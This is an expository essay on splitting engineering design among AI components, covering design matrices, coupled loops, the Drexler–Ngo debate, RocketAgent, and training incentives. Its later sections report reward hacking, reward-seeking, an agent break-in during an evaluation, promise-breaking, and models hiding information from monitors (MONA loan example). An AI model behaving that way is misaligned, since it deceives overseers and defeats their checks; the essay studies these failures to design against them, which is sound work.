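When the variables in a design depend on one another in a circuit, no order of work gives every task its inputs before it starts. Conventional planning techniques such as the critical path method don't deal with these circuits. *The design structure system* (Steward, 1981) presents techniques for deciding where designers should start from an estimate and how they should repeat the work to improve that estimate.

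His method led to the design structure matrix, which *Introduction to DSM* describes as a square table of the relationships between a system's elements. The table lists the same elements down the side and along the top. A team might fill one in for the drone as follows, where an X means that the designer of the part on the left needs to know something about the part at the top.

| | Propellers | Motors | Battery | Frame | Latch | Camera |
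|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propellers | – | X | | X | | |
| Motors | X | – | X | | | |
| Battery | | X | – | X | | |
| Frame | X | X | X | – | X | |
| Latch | | | | | – | X |
| Camera | | | | | X | – |

The frame designer, for example, needs the propellers' diameter to set the arms' length, and needs to know how hard a swinging parcel will pull on the latch. The latch must stay shut until the camera shows that the ground is clear, and the camera must be mounted where the parcel won't block its view.

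The matrix contains 12 dependencies. A firm with an electrical and a mechanical department might give the motors, battery and camera to one component and the propellers, frame and latch to another. Seven dependencies would then cross the boundary between the components. If one component instead takes the four parts that keep the drone in the air and the other takes the latch and camera, only one dependency crosses. There are 31 ways to split six parts into two groups, and every other split has more dependencies crossing the boundary.

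That one dependency also runs in a single direction. The frame designer needs the load on the latch, but nobody designing the latch or the camera needs anything from the other four parts, so the delivery gear can be designed first. The other four parts are harder because the nine dependencies among them form circuits that no reordering removes. According to *Design Structure Matrices Tutorial*, most engineering applications have cyclic dependencies like these.

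Counting marks treats every dependency as equally strong, which is rarely true. *Design and Structure Matrix (DSM)* describes versions that use numbers instead of marks, and suggests using a matrix to trace how a change to one part spreads to others. With numbers, a builder could use Simon's limit ε to ignore the weakest dependencies, though the matrix would still omit any that nobody thought of.

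### Coupled and uncoupled functions

Nam Suh (1996), in *Introduction to Axiomatic Design*, compares what a product has to do with the choices the designer can make. He calls the things it has to do functional requirements (FRs) and the choices design parameters (DPs), and relates them by a matrix A:

{FRs} = [A]{DPs}

Suppose the drone has just two requirements, a noise limit and a hover time, and the designer can choose the size of the propellers and the size of the battery. The equation then becomes

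noise = A₁₁ × propeller size + A₁₂ × battery size

hover time = A₂₁ × propeller size + A₂₂ × battery size

If A₁₂ and A₂₁ are both zero, the design is *uncoupled*. One component can choose the propellers to meet the noise limit while another chooses the battery to meet the hover time, without exchanging information. If only A₁₂ is zero, the design is *decoupled*. The propellers have to be chosen first because they affect both requirements, and the battery can then make up any missing hover time. If neither is zero, the design is *coupled*. According to *Fundamental Principles Behind Axiomatic Design*, setting the parameters of a coupled design requires iteration, and designers should avoid such designs.

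In a real drone A₁₂ isn't quite zero, because a bigger battery adds weight and the propellers have to work harder to lift it. A designer could treat the effect as zero and leave a margin in the noise limit if the change in the battery is small, but shouldn't if the battery doubles in size.

Suh's Independence Axiom requires designers to keep the functional requirements independent, which a diagonal or triangular matrix achieves. He claims that all good designs have this property. This is a sensible aim, but the claim is hard to accept for aircraft, where weight alone connects most functions. Suh also explains that independent functions don't need separate physical parts, a point that is often misread. An aluminium drinks can has only three pieces but, by one manufacturer's count, about 12 functions, such as holding the pressure, stacking and opening easily. A builder who gives each physical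 part of the drone its own component may therefore have divided it badly, because one arm of the frame holds a motor, sets the space for a propeller and protects a cable.

Whether a design is coupled also depends on the requirements. Suh gives the example of an ordinary refrigerator door, which is a good design if it only has to give access to the food. If it must also save energy, it is a poor design, because every opening lets cold air out. Similarly, a pharmacy that adds "quiet" to its requirements after the work has started may turn two separate jobs into one.

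### The mass loop

The parts that keep the drone in the air contain a loop that no choice of boundary removes. Suppose the parcel, latch, camera and other fixed parts weigh 2.5 kg. The battery has to make up 0.30 of the total mass M to give enough flight time, and the structure, which here includes the motors and propellers, has to make up 0.25. Then

M = 2.5 + 0.30M + 0.25M = 2.5 + 0.55M

so 0.45M = 2.5, and M is 5.56 kg.

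If one component sizes the battery and another sizes the structure, neither has a value for M, so both start as if the 2.5 kg were the whole drone. The battery component returns 0.75 kg and the structure component returns 0.63 kg, which raises the total to 3.88 kg. Repeating the calculation with each new total gives 4.63 kg, then 5.05, 5.28 and 5.40. Each exchange cuts the error to 0.55 of its previous value, so after seven exchanges the total is within 1% of the answer. If the library holds a similar drone that weighed 5 kg, starting from that figure takes only four exchanges.

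Longer flights need a larger share of battery, and the loop becomes less forgiving:

| Battery's share of M | Battery and structure together | Final mass | Exchanges to get within 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.55 | 5.56 kg | 7 |
| 0.60 | 0.85 | 16.7 kg | 28 |
| 0.80 | 1.05 | None | Never |

At a battery share of 0.80 and a structure share of 0.25, every extra kilogram of drone needs another 1.05 kg of battery and structure. The total goes from 2.5 kg to 5.13, 7.88 and 10.78, and keeps growing. No finite drone meets the requirement, because the two shares add up to more than 1. Each component correctly sizes its own part for any total mass, but neither has the information needed to discover the problem, so somebody has to add the two shares.

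A coordinator that keeps the successive totals can do this early. Each increase is 0.85 times the previous one at a battery share of 0.60, and 1.05 times at a share of 0.80. The coordinator can calculate that ratio from three totals and, in a loop this simple, the final mass too. A cut-off at 150 kg, like the one in Burela and Sujit's AeroEval program, would also stop the impossible drone, but only at the 28th exchange. Stopping once the total changes by less than 100 g is also risky, because at a share of 0.60 it would leave the estimate more than half a kilogram too low.

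Multidisciplinary design optimisation is the branch of engineering that handles such loops. One method repeats the exchange for each candidate design until the numbers agree, and only then scores the candidate. In another, an optimising program chooses a trial value for M, say 6 kg, and gives it to both components, which can then work at the same time. The program adjusts the trial value until it equals the sum of the parts. With a battery share of 0.80, the sum exceeds every trial value by at least 2.5 kg, which shows that no value of M works. *RocketAgent* (He, Mao and colleagues, 2026), a study of rocket-engine design, points out that these methods assume someone has already defined the variables, objectives, constraints and interfaces. The methods therefore help a builder coordinate a division but not choose one.

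The builder could also break the loop by designing the structure for a fixed drone weight. A structure strong enough for an 8 kg drone weighs 2 kg, whichever battery the drone uses. The total is then M = 4.5 + 0.30M, or 6.43 kg. The battery component can finish its work in one calculation, and later battery changes don't require a new structure unless the drone exceeds 8 kg. However, the drone is 0.87 kg heavier than it needed to be. A firm that changes its batteries every few months may find this worthwhile, but a firm competing on range probably won't.

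Fixed shares also make the loop look safer than it is. *Simon on complexity* (2013), a commentary on Simon's later work, identifies non-linearity as a problem for near-decomposability, and the drone has a good example. In the hover formula that Wilhelm and colleagues use, power grows with mass to the power 3/2. With the same propellers, a heavier drone therefore needs a battery that is a larger *share* of its mass. Let the battery weigh kM^(3/2), where k is proportional to the hover time:

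M = 2.5 + 0.25M + kM^(3/2)

If k is chosen so that the battery is 0.30 of the total mass at 5.56 kg, the answer is the same as before. But when the required hover time is about 24% above the original, the mass reaches 10 kg, and for longer times the equation has no solution. A battery component that assumed the battery's share of the mass depended only on hover time would have predicted 6.6 kg at that limit, and that much longer flights were possible. The two components would still exchange the right quantity, total mass, but the battery component would be using a rule that holds only near the original design.

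### Tasks that may not separate

The parts of a drone affect one another through quantities that engineers can measure. In *Comments on CAIS* (2019), a response to Drexler's comprehensive AI services, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that many complex tasks are harder to divide than that. His example was writing the response itself. He had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind most of the time. The impression came from conversations and reading, drew on a wide range of background knowledge, and changed frequently as he wrote. Ngo didn't see how several services could share the job of understanding a high-level idea, or how one service that did all the understanding would work with another that wrote the essay.

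Simon counts books as hierarchies because they divide into chapters, sections and paragraphs. But a finished book can divide into chapters even if separate writers couldn't have produced them without talking to each other. Similarly, a parts list shows how a finished drone divides into components, but it is little help in deciding how to divide the work of designing it.

Ngo allows that an advanced AI could have modules, but he expects that requiring humans to specify each module's role and interfaces, or even just to understand them, would make a system very uncompetitive with one that learns its own internal structure. He thinks people aren't clever enough to know which structures work best. As evidence, he cites end-to-end training, in which developers train one system on the whole task instead of building it from hand-designed stages. This was already beating other approaches on the relatively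 simple tasks of 2019. He adds that Drexler can't give up the requirement, because Drexler's scheme depends on each service having a specific, known task. Otherwise each lobe of a human brain would count as a service, and the combination of lobes would be unsafe in all the usual ways.

Drexler argues that human organisations already divide design work much as he proposes. He argues in his 2019 report that most specialised knowledge has little to do with other specialised knowledge. An organic chemist and a financial manager can train and work separately, and the person coordinating a chemical plant needs only a limited part of what each knows. Drexler thinks this would hold even without human limits on memory and communication. He also describes a translation network that, during training, divided sentence fragments among thousands of small "expert" networks, although translating a sentence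 looks like a single task.

The translation example supports using modules in general, but it supports Ngo's position at least as much as Drexler's. The network learned its own divisions, and Drexler himself says the experts specialised in peculiar ways. No engineer specified in advance what each expert was for, and a reviewer would struggle to tell whether an expert had done its job.

The argument from organisations is stronger. Aircraft manufacturers successfully build aircraft with thousands of engineers working to written interfaces. But this doesn't show whether the divisions come from the product or from the people. *Why You Can’t Just Swap Humans for AI with MIT Professor Armando Solar-Lezama* (Woods, 2026) reports Solar-Lezama's view that human organisations evolved to compensate for human shortcomings such as forgetfulness. If a firm separates its battery and frame teams only because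 nobody can master both subjects, an AI system that has mastered both may gain nothing from the separation. Drexler's pairing of chemistry with finance doesn't help here, because those subjects have little to do with each other, while the designs of the battery and the frame depend on each other.

Simon remarks that the formal hierarchy of a human organisation exists only on paper, and that real organisations have many other connections between their parts. For example, a battery engineer might hear over lunch that the frame is heavier than planned and order a different cell. AI services with strict inputs and outputs have no such informal contact, so either their interfaces have to include that information or somebody has to allow an extra channel for questions.

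Ngo's objection is strongest at the beginning, when someone has to decide whether the drone should have wings at all. That decision affects range, noise, landing and cost together, and no part of it makes much sense alone. The objection weakens as the design becomes more detailed and the parts begin to exchange loads, voltages and dimensions. It would be reasonable for one component to propose whole concepts and for people to choose among them before the work is divided. The structure that weighs 0.87 kg too much is a small example of the penalty Ngo predicts for using an interface that people can understand. Only experiments can show whether such penalties stay small for hard designs.

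### A rocket engine that changed its operating point

RocketAgent, a system built by He and colleagues, produces preliminary designs for small rocket thrust chambers, where the propellants burn before the exhaust leaves through the nozzle. In the main case, the chamber had to produce 500 newtons of thrust from liquid oxygen and a kerosene fuel. The fuel cools the chamber by flowing through channels in its wall before burning. The ratio of oxygen to fuel therefore affects the engine's efficiency, the heat in the chamber, the amount of coolant and the design of the injectors that spray the propellants in.

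RocketAgent began with the ratio of oxygen to fuel that gives the most thrust for a given flow of propellant. It tried 74 cooling designs at that ratio, and none met all the limits on temperature, pressure loss, strength and manufacturing. He and colleagues note that the search was limited, so it doesn't prove that no workable design exists. The user had agreed at the start that if the cooling search failed, the system could use a mixture with more fuel but could not change the chamber pressure. RocketAgent moved to 1.09 kg of oxygen per kilogram of fuel, where eight of 70 cooling designs passed, and recalculated the flows and the shape of the chamber.

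A fixed sequence from performance to cooling to injectors would have stopped at the first of those searches. Here, a failure in one part of the design changed a decision already made in an earlier part. Because the system had conditional approval in advance, the work could continue without anyone standing by. The condition also limited the system's choices, so it could not do whatever would make the cooling work.

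The programs share a typed design record to keep their calculations consistent. It holds the accepted requirements, parameters, files, evidence and decisions, and its entries include their units, sources, versions and dependencies. A tool can propose a change, but the change enters the record only after it passes the relevant checks and, if it is consequential, an engineer approves it. Changes that fail a check go into a separate log.

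When the record changes, software follows the dependencies, marks every affected result as out of date and lists the calculations to repeat, in order. Another check compares the files going into a simulation with the current record and rejects any that are out of date, even if they are otherwise intact. The project therefore has something like a working design structure matrix, which the software uses after each change.

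He and colleagues tested these safeguards in three controlled scenarios, running each with and without the revision checks. Before running any of them, they wrote down which results should become invalid.

| Scenario | Checks on | Checks off |
|---|---|---|
| Change the mixture ratio from 1.09 to 1.095 | Marks 24 items in 11 stages as out of date and adds seven stages to the work to repeat | Detects none of them |
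| Change a material property that only the structural analysis uses | Marks five items in four stages as out of date | Detects none of them |
| Submit an old geometry file | Refuses it | Accepts it |

All six runs stopped before any simulation started, and they tested ordinary software, not the language model's judgement. In three cases that its developers chose, the software correctly followed the dependencies in its record. It would still miss any dependency that was not recorded. It also seems to ignore the size of a change, since a change of less than half a per cent in the mixture ratio invalidated 24 items. A builder might prefer that changes within a stated margin invalidate nothing, as long as an engineer sets the margin.

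RocketAgent is only partly an example of what Drexler proposed. The calculations, the record and the checks are separate, but a single tool-using agent running GPT-5.6 Sol is responsible for the plan. It chooses the next step, interprets the results and decides when to go back. A few auxiliary agents did bounded jobs such as early information retrieval. So the study offers good evidence that divided tools can cope with coupling when one component keeps track of the whole design. According to the objection from structure, that component is also where agency would return. The study doesn't test whether several components could have managed the plan together.

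It is also one design, and all the evidence for it comes from simulation. He and colleagues say their work doesn't establish how the engine would ignite or shut down, whether combustion would be stable, or how many firings the chamber would survive. They didn't compare the agent with a fixed script with the same fallback, which might have handled the cooling failure just as well.

The same study includes an example of a well-placed boundary. He and colleagues swapped between three nozzle shapes while keeping the same reference points at the injector face, the end of the chamber, the throat and the exit. The geometry software handled all three, with errors of no more than 0.1 mm in the reconstructed profiles. A component that kept those reference points could redesign the nozzle without requiring changes to the geometry component.

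### Signs of a bad cut

Nobody knows all the dependencies in a new design, so some of the boundaries will be wrong. A builder can find many of the wrong ones in the project's records.

Repeated rework is the easiest sign to measure. Two components in a loop will always revise each other's results a few times, as the battery and structure components did. If the revisions shrink quickly, the boundary is probably fine. If each revision is nearly as large as the last, the boundary runs through a strong loop, and it may take less work to give both parts to one component or to fix one quantity with a margin. If the revisions grow, more exchanges won't help, and somebody has to go back to the client about the requirement.

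Stale or mismatched inputs are harder to spot, because the calculation that uses them may run without errors. During RocketAgent's cooling work, a structural program reported a pass, but the agent had given it a temperature profile that didn't match the selected cooling design. The agent noticed the mismatch when it inspected the results, corrected the input and repeated the calculation. A single mismatch may need only an added check. If mismatches keep appearing at the same boundary, too much information is probably crossing it, and the builder should look for a boundary that fewer numbers have to cross.

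Some parts pass every test individually but fail when combined. He and colleagues considered engines with four and with five injectors. In both cases, a single injector met its targets in simulation, and the simulated combustion in the whole chamber was also acceptable. But they rejected the five-injector layout because the oxygen flow to one injector was 6.51% away from the average, over the 5% limit. The largest deviation in the four-injector layout was 3.11%. Testing a single injector could not have revealed the problem, because it depended on how the flow divided among all five.

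The drone's camera could fail in a similar way. It may take sharp pictures on the bench but blurred ones in the air, because the propellers shake it. The matrix above has no mark for that, so the camera component would never have received a vibration limit. Adding the mark raises the dependencies that cross the boundary from one to two, still the fewest of any split into two groups. The boundary can stay where it is, but the camera component now needs the propellers' vibration as an input, and the latch and camera can no longer be finished until someone has chosen the propellers.

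## Keeping each component to its task

Once the latch and the camera have their own component, the builder has to make sure that it only designs latches and cameras. Calling it "non-agentic" doesn't help much, because the term only describes what the component lacks. An engineer needs properties to set before a job starts, and an inspector needs ways to test them. Four properties cover most of the definition: a bounded task and budget, no memory from one job to the next, no power to alter itself, and no objective over states of the world. The last means that the component's objective concerns only the result it returns.

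### Limits that software can enforce

| Property | How to set it | How to test it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded task and budget | A separate program stops the component when its time, computing or money runs out | Give it a job with no end and see whether it stops | Harm within the budget |
| No memory across jobs | Every job starts from the same saved state, and only approved files survive it | Plant a random code word in one job and look for it in the next | Habits in the trained weights |
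| No power to alter itself | Weights, instructions and tests are read-only | Try to change them using the component's own permissions | Influence on the people who retrain it |
| No objective over world states | Developers choose the training data and the reward | Change what the component has reason to expect and watch what it does | Situations that nobody tried |

Ordinary software can enforce the limits on budget, memory and self-alteration, whatever the model has learned. Drexler argues that restricting resources and information at a component's boundaries limits what it can do, even if nobody understands its algorithm. A layout generator for the pharmacy's drone can't order motors if it has no network connection, and it can't spend six months trying to get them ordered if it shuts down after an hour.

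Wiping a generator's memory between jobs does not remove the habits it learned in training. A generator that has learned to favour one supplier's batteries will favour them in every job. Retraining also carries information forward. If developers train next year's generator on this year's scores, a habit that raised those scores will be stronger next year, even if the memory was wiped after every run.

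Developers control a network's objective only indirectly, by choosing the training examples and the reward. The network learns something that does well on these, which may or may not be the intended task. Whether a component has aims beyond its task therefore depends on how training works, and Drexler's case relies on an argument about that.

### The selection argument

Drexler expects optimisation to keep a component more closely to its task, because off-task activity uses up time and computing. Suppose the layout generator has an hour per job and developers reward it for the best layout it finds. If it spends ten minutes on something irrelevant, it examines a sixth fewer layouts, and its best one will on average be slightly worse. Training should therefore make this behaviour rarer. On this view, strong optimisation is a safeguard because it reduces activity the task doesn't need.

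A formula from evolutionary biology helps to show when this works. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive it for reinforcement learning, the kind of training in which a model produces attempts, a grader scores them, and an update makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Let s be 1 for an attempt that shows some habit and 0 for one that doesn't, and let T be the average of s, so that T is the habit's share of all attempts. Let ω be the factor by which an update changes an attempt's probability. Then the change in T is

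ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive if attempts with the habit tend to gain probability. This is the Price equation without its second term, which is zero as long as the habit can be read off the attempt itself.

Suppose the generator tries to get extra computing time in 20% of its attempts. If those attempts find worse layouts and the update makes them 0.9 times as likely, the share falls to 18%, as Drexler predicts. But if the extra computing time leads to better layouts and those attempts become 1.1 times as likely, the share rises to 22%. That raises the odds of the habit by about 13%, and at that rate more than half of all attempts would show it after 12 updates. The formula depends only on whether an activity goes along with a higher score, not on whether the activity belongs to the task.

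What a model learns from such rewards can carry over into new situations. During an evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026), Alex Meinke, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, attributes the break-in to the models' pursuit of high reward. Meinke points out that training had surely never rewarded them for hacking into Hugging Face, so they must have generalised from something broader.

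A habit can also spread without helping if it tends to occur alongside something that does help. Soubki and colleagues call this hitchhiking, and they tested the formula on a very small language model, with half a billion parameters. The model answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a hint, such as "Another person suggested D." The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. The hint was right 10% to 90% of the time, depending on the training run. After 100 updates, models whose training hints had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint in a separate test. With four options, a hint that is right half the time is more accurate than a random guess, and the model had learned to rely on it. A drone generator trained on jobs where the client's guess about the battery was usually right might learn to copy the guess.

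The same study simulated 512 prompts with 16 possible answers each, few enough to calculate everything exactly. A trait rose when it was positively correlated with answer quality, fell when the correlation was negative, and did not change when no answer displayed it. This is a problem for the selection argument, because training can't remove a trait that never appears. If the generator never had a network connection in training, its scores provide no information about what it would do with one, so the builder has to keep the connection closed.

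Drexler's argument also depends on developers penalizing wasted effort. If they score only the final layout, idling for ten minutes doesn't lower the score unless the hour runs out. Penalizing the use of time and computing would bring the reward closer to what he assumes, but it wouldn't discourage shortcuts that save time.

### Components that work for the grader

Working out what the grader rewards, and doing that, is an off-task strategy that scores well in almost any training programme. Meinke distinguishes it from the older problem of *reward hacking*, in which a model does something its designers didn't intend and scores well for it. A *reward-seeking* model reasons about what would score well and acts on the answer, which doesn't always lead to reward hacking. For example, a generator might notice that it could fake a noise figure, conclude that the tester would probably catch it,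 and report the true figure. The inspector would then see no sign of trouble, and nobody would know what the generator would do with a tester it could fool.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for reward-seeking by training two copies of a model on different sets of made-up documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other set swaps these preferences. Both copies were then given the same job. A model that aims only to do what its developers want should follow the leadership in both cases. The more its behaviour follows the grader, the more reward-seeking it is. Putting the claims in training documents instead of the prompt made the model less likely to recognise a test and act accordingly.

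They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points of a capabilities-focused training run that included no safety training. In one task, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest and could finish the task only by breaking that promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
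|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it had read any of the documents, so the documents didn't teach it to lie. They showed that its honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. On 14 coding evaluations, the versions also moved towards the grader's preferences as training went on, even on matters as trivial as quotation mark style. Their preferences between other authorities, such as users and developers, changed comparatively little.

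These are unfinished versions of a model from 2025, and other models may differ. In December 2026, vigji tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this sort of training, and did not find the effect (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*). Reinforcement learning may not always produce reward-seeking, but a builder who buys a model off the shelf has no grounds to assume that it didn't in that model.

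*Physics of RL*, a forum post with a simple mathematical model, suggests that training programmes are riskier when their tasks are more varied. It assumes that an AI model can score well on each task either through skills specific to that task or by reasoning about the reward. With a single task, reasoning about the reward comes to dominate only if it works better from the start or improves faster. With many different tasks, whatever the model learns about graders on one task helps on the others, while skill at designing latches doesn't help much with writing poetry. Reward-seeking therefore becomes more likely to dominate as training becomes more varied, even if it starts out very improbable. The post leaves out penalties for slow or lengthy reasoning, which Drexler relies on, and assumes that getting better at a task in one of these ways doesn't help with the other. Apollo Research's *Toward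 a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and tests it on several training set-ups.

If the toy model is roughly right, it supports Drexler's 2019 position over his 2023 one. A rotor service trained only on rotors has had few chances to learn about graders in general. Using one general model in every role loses that advantage, because developers train such models on as many kinds of task as they can find. A builder could compromise by using narrow models where a component's output is hard to check, and general ones where a physical test will expose any cheating.

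A narrow task is not enough by itself, though. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model only to investigate other models and report hidden bad behaviour. They first tried two ways of scoring each investigation on its own. Both times the auditor learned to cheat, either by manufacturing alarming findings or by stating conclusions it hadn't established, even though its task was as bounded as any in Drexler's diagram. Rosu and Wang got better results by having a judge compare two investigations of the same target, and by making half of the training targets harmless so that false alarms were no longer rewarded. The auditor then matched a much larger model, with very few false alarms. Someone training a critic to find faults in parcel latches should likewise include many latches without faults.

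A known risk of penalising the cheating that monitors catch is that the model learns to cheat in ways they miss. In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) instead let the model learn from flagged attempts, but only in a separate set of parameters that they deleted after training. The deletion could also remove cheating that the monitors had not detected. So far they have shown this only with small models and simple monitors.

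Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes a study in which Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find. The resulting model cheated readily on graded tasks, but it was no worse than the normal version on alignment tests unrelated to hacking or grades. It would misbehave on those tests too if the prompt said that somebody would grade the answer and a grader was plainly visible. This limit on the cheating is reassuring for a chatbot but helps little with a layout generator, because a tester scores everything the generator produces, so every job will look like a graded one.

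The effects of training on good behaviour can also generalise. OpenAI researchers mixed a small amount of training on traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction into an otherwise normal programme, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models broadly safer*. The model improved on 44 of 53 independent benchmarks, including some for deception and reward hacking. This suggests that a component's behaviour depends on all of its training, not only on the reward for its own task, which is a reason to ask suppliers about the earlier stages of training as well as the last.

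Some current models also cheat less than their predecessors. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports results from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, with 25 scenarios that offer a chance to cheat. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 4.1% of the time, while models from several other companies had rates in double figures. If each of the generator's 200 layouts offered the same temptation, Astra would cheat on one or two layouts per job and Fable on about eight. Most layouts will be less tempting than scenarios designed to invite cheating. But the benchmark only measures whether a model cheats, so a reward-seeking model that avoids cheating because it expects to be caught will pass.

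### Scoring advice as if the client had taken it

Components tend to learn whatever their score rewards, so the choice of what to score is very important. One good choice is Drexler's rule for advice, which scores a proposal on its value *if accepted*.

Suppose the conversation component can offer the pharmacy one of two proposals. An honest proposal is worth 10 to the pharmacy, which accepts it half the time because it discloses that the drone will be noisy on take-off. A slanted proposal leads to a drone worth only 8, but it reads so well that the pharmacy accepts it 90% of the time.

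| | Value if accepted | Chance of acceptance | Value × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest proposal | 10 | 50% | 5.0 |
| Slanted proposal | 8 | 90% | 7.2 |

An adviser trained on the last column learns to make the slanted proposal, and would keep making it unless clients accepted the honest one 72% of the time. Training on the first column teaches it to make the honest proposal instead.

The rule has a trap in the word "if". Developers might apply it by averaging the results of the proposals that clients really did accept. That treats acceptance as evidence, and it lets persuasion back in by another door. Imagine a winged drone that is worth 14 to large pharmacies with a technician on the staff and only 2 to small ones without. The two sorts are equally common, and the adviser can't tell which it is talking to. If every client took the winged drone, the average value would be 8, so the honest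 proposal, worth 10 to anyone, is better. Now let the adviser describe the winged drone in heavy jargon, so that 90% of the large pharmacies accept and only 10% of the small ones do. The average among those who accepted is

(0.9 × 14 + 0.1 × 2) / (0.9 + 0.1) = 12.8

and the winged drone beats the honest proposal. The drone is no better than before. The adviser has raised its score by putting off the customers who would have dragged it down.

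The score has to treat acceptance as an intervention instead, and be based on what would happen if someone made the client build the drone. The winged drone then scores 8, whatever the wording. Scoring this way is often easy in engineering, because a simulator can evaluate every proposal, including those that clients turned down. Where no simulator exists, as with the neighbours' patience, a developer could run a trial in which clients agree in advance to take whichever proposal a coin toss selects.

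Even with a proper intervention, the rule only makes the adviser indifferent to whether it persuades the client. If a flattering description and an accurate description of the same drone lead to the same value, they get the same score, and the adviser's choice between them may depend on habits from earlier training. Drexler suggests offering several options with projected costs, benefits and risks, which at least gives the client figures to check.

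### MONA: training one step at a time

The advice rule removes a single bad incentive, while *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) addresses a whole class of them. It presents a Google DeepMind method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, for dealing with multi-step reward hacking, in which an early action makes an undeserved reward possible later.

Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an action for everything that follows from it. At step i, training favours the action that maximises

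rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …

where each r is the reward at one step and γ is a discount, at most 1, on later rewards. This is how a model learns to plan, and also how it learns to plan a fraud. MONA cuts off everything after the current step and adds an overseer's opinion:

rᵢ(immediate) + rᵢ(approval)

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be for the rest of the job. The model can still learn actions that help later, but only if the overseer can foresee that they will help. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a model trained this way has no incentive to influence later states or later rewards. It still has an incentive to influence the approval it is about to receive.

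They compared MONA with ordinary training in three small settings, using the same reward information for both.

In the setting closest to engineering, a language model wrote ten test cases for a programming problem, then wrote a program and was scored by running the tests on it. A second model marked the test cases for correctness but not for coverage. Under ordinary training, the first model learned to write correct tests that were trivially easy to pass, so it got excellent scores even though a separate set of proper tests showed that its programs were bad. MONA led to lower training scores but better programs, and the pattern held over ten repetitions of each method.

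The second setting was a simulated loan office. The model rewrote each application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers had set up the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the sign of the cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model trained in the ordinary way soon stopped triggering the monitor, but it still scored higher than is possible without knowing the nationality. It had learned to hide the nationality in its tone. When a Welsh teacher and an English teacher had the same finances, it described the Welsh teacher's debts calmly and the English teacher's with concern. The MONA model levelled off at about the best score possible without nationality, and swapping the nationality made no difference to it.

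The third was a toy world in which a program pushes blocks into a hole, watched by a camera that is supposed to end the game after one block. Programs that planned far enough ahead pushed a block in front of the camera and collected the reward twice. A program that looked only one step ahead, guided by accurate approval, delivered its block and stopped. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, the program had to look further ahead to deliver a block at all, but there was still a range of planning lengths at which it did so without cheating.

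The programming test has a direct parallel in the drone project. Suppose one component writes the tests for "quiet" and another proposes layouts. If developers train both on how well the finished layouts score, training will reward the first component for making the tests easy. This can happen even if the first component knows nothing about the second, and it happens more easily if a single model fills both roles. Under MONA, developers would train the first component only on an acoustics engineer's judgment of the tests.

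The engineer's approval has to depend on whether a step looks sensible, not on its observed consequences, such as how the project turned out, even though those may seem more objective. Farquhar and colleagues tried using consequences in the loan office. They scored each rewritten application by letting a frozen copy of the decision-maker act on it and checking whether it decided correctly. The cheating came back, because the rewriter learned to slant its tone for the frozen copy. In a design system, simulation results can therefore reward the component that proposes layouts, because its work ends with the layout, but they shouldn't reward the components that wrote the requirements or the tests.

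This is in tension with the advice rule, because approval is close to being the chance of acceptance, and a MONA component that flatters its overseer gets a higher reward. Farquhar and colleagues say that the method does nothing about single-step hacks, and that letting the model explain itself before the overseer decides can make them more likely. A builder who uses both ideas should therefore show the overseer the tests or the layout without the component's arguments for them. The steps also have to be small enough for the overseer to judge, so for the drone, the overseer might be asked to approve a set of noise tests rather than a complete specification.

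MONA sacrifices some performance. When AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, its most famous move looked like a blunder to experts at the time. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that MONA could have produced it, because no overseer would have approved it. An engineering equivalent would be a frame that looks wrong to every structural engineer but flies very well. The researchers don't recommend the method for the systems of 2025, where better monitoring should be enough, and present it as preparation for systems whose plans people can't evaluate. Their experiments used a small model, two-step tasks and a toy world, so the results may not carry over unchanged to a design job with hundreds of steps. The principle of not rewarding a component for what happens after its own step is much easier to adopt, and sacrifices little performance where the steps are separate anyway.

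### Scientist AI: predicting instead of acting

Bengio and colleagues go further in their 2025 proposal for Scientist AI, a system with no actions to reward. One of its two parts would generate theories that might explain the available data, and the other would use them to answer questions with probabilities. The system should weigh all the theories that fit the data instead of committing to one, so that it reports uncertainty where they disagree. Its training would score it on how well it explains data, not on what people do with its answers.

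In the drone project, an engineer might ask how likely a given layout is to hover for 25 minutes at freezing point. A good answer might be 60%, with most of the doubt coming from the battery. A separate, ordinary search program could then go through thousands of layouts and keep the promising ones. Bengio and colleagues also propose using the system as a guard for other AI systems. It would estimate the chance that a proposed action would do harm, and the action would be blocked if that chance was too high. In a design system, this guard would naturally go between the shortlist and the purchasing service.

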